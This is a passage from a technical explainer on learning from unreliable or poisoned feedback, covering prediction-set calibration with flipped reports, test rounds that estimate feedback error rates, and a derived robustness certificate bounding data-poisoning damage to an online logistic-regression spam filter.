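Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to ignore reports that can't be true. A reported miss must be false if the threshold is so high that the list contains every label, and a reported success must be false if the threshold is so low that the list is empty. This filter removes the third term of the bound and has no drawback. But it doesn't help against ordinary hidden misses, because a threshold that settles at a 20 per cent error rate can stay between those two extremes throughout.

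The second remedy, active compensation, adds tests. In some rounds the system shows either a full list, which always contains the right answer, or an empty one, which never does. The correct feedback for these rounds is known in advance, so the system can count how often the feedback it receives is false and correct later updates accordingly. When the target error rate is 10 per cent, it shows nine full lists for every empty one, which keeps the overall error rate on target during the tests.

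The researchers tested filtering and active compensation on 10,000 photographs in 100 classes, with reports flipped at random. The ordinary method's lists grew until they contained nearly all the classes. Filtering shortened them considerably but was still too cautious. With 50 test rounds at the start, active compensation kept the error rate close to 10 per cent even when flips were frequent.

A second experiment used ratings of photographs and errors that came in long runs. Half of all reports were false overall, but in one setting the feedback stayed true or false for an average of 200 rounds before it switched. The system tested the feedback once at the start of each short interval to determine whether to trust the reports that followed, and coverage stayed near the target. With longer intervals, the test results became outdated and the lists became too long again.

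These experiments flipped reports in both directions, which made the ordinary method too cautious. Success-filtered learning more often suffers from hidden failures, and in that case the first version of active compensation could do harm, because it estimates a single error rate and applies it to both misses and successes. Suppose half the misses are hidden and every success is reported correctly. False reports then appear only in tests with empty lists, and make up about 5 per cent of all tests. From this the system calculates that a true error rate of 10 per cent would produce 14 per cent reported misses, and it adjusts the threshold until it reaches that figure. Since only half the misses are reported, the true rate ends up at 28 per cent, worse than the 20 per cent without any correction. Estimating the two error rates separately should solve this, because full lists reveal one and empty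 lists the other. That would still require the source of the feedback to treat tests like ordinary rounds, and an attacker who recognised an empty list could answer that one honestly.

### Certificates for classifiers that learn from a stream

A classifier that updates on a stream of examples has many parameters, and an attacker can alter the inputs as well as the labels. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, by Yizhen Wang and Kamalika Chaudhuri (2018), treats the attack as an optimisation problem and distinguishes an attacker who cares only about the final model from one who wants to do damage throughout the stream. In a 2019 study of defences, Wang, Chaudhuri and Somesh Jha found that an attacker's success against common filters depends on how easy the learning problem is.

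Such experiments test particular attacks. A certificate is a proven limit on what any attack of a given size can do, including one that watches the learner and adapts. For a simple classifier we can derive one directly. Suppose a spam filter uses logistic regression, a standard method that multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and adds up the results. After every message it changes its list of weights w to

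w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg,

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the error on that message grows fastest, η is a small step size and λ slowly shrinks old weights. If the filter scales every message to a length of at most 1, g is never longer than 1 either.

Two copies of the filter receive the same stream, except that an attacker has replaced some of the second copy's examples. Let D be the distance between their weights. An honest example multiplies D by at most 1 − ηλ, because it pulls both copies towards similar answers. A replaced example can also add as much as 2η to D, if it pulls with full force in the opposite direction to the original. With η = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and at least 100 examples from one replacement to the next, D never exceeds 0.21. No message's score can differ by more than 0.21 between the copies, so the attacker can't change the verdict on any message that the honest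 copy scores more than 0.21 from the boundary.

If the attacker can replace every tenth example, the limit rises to about 2.0, which may be too large to protect many verdicts. The limit is also pessimistic, because it assumes that every false example pulls the filter as hard as possible in the one direction that matters for the message being judged. In practice, an example pulls less once the filter has learned it, and few honest examples are the exact opposite of a false one, so many messages without a certificate are probably safe.

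The proof also requires both copies to receive the same honest examples with the same labels. A filter that labels its own training data breaks this condition, because a small shift in its weights can change which messages it accepts and therefore which labels it learns from next. Each changed label counts as another replaced example, even though the attacker never touched it, so the number of replacements no longer has a known limit.
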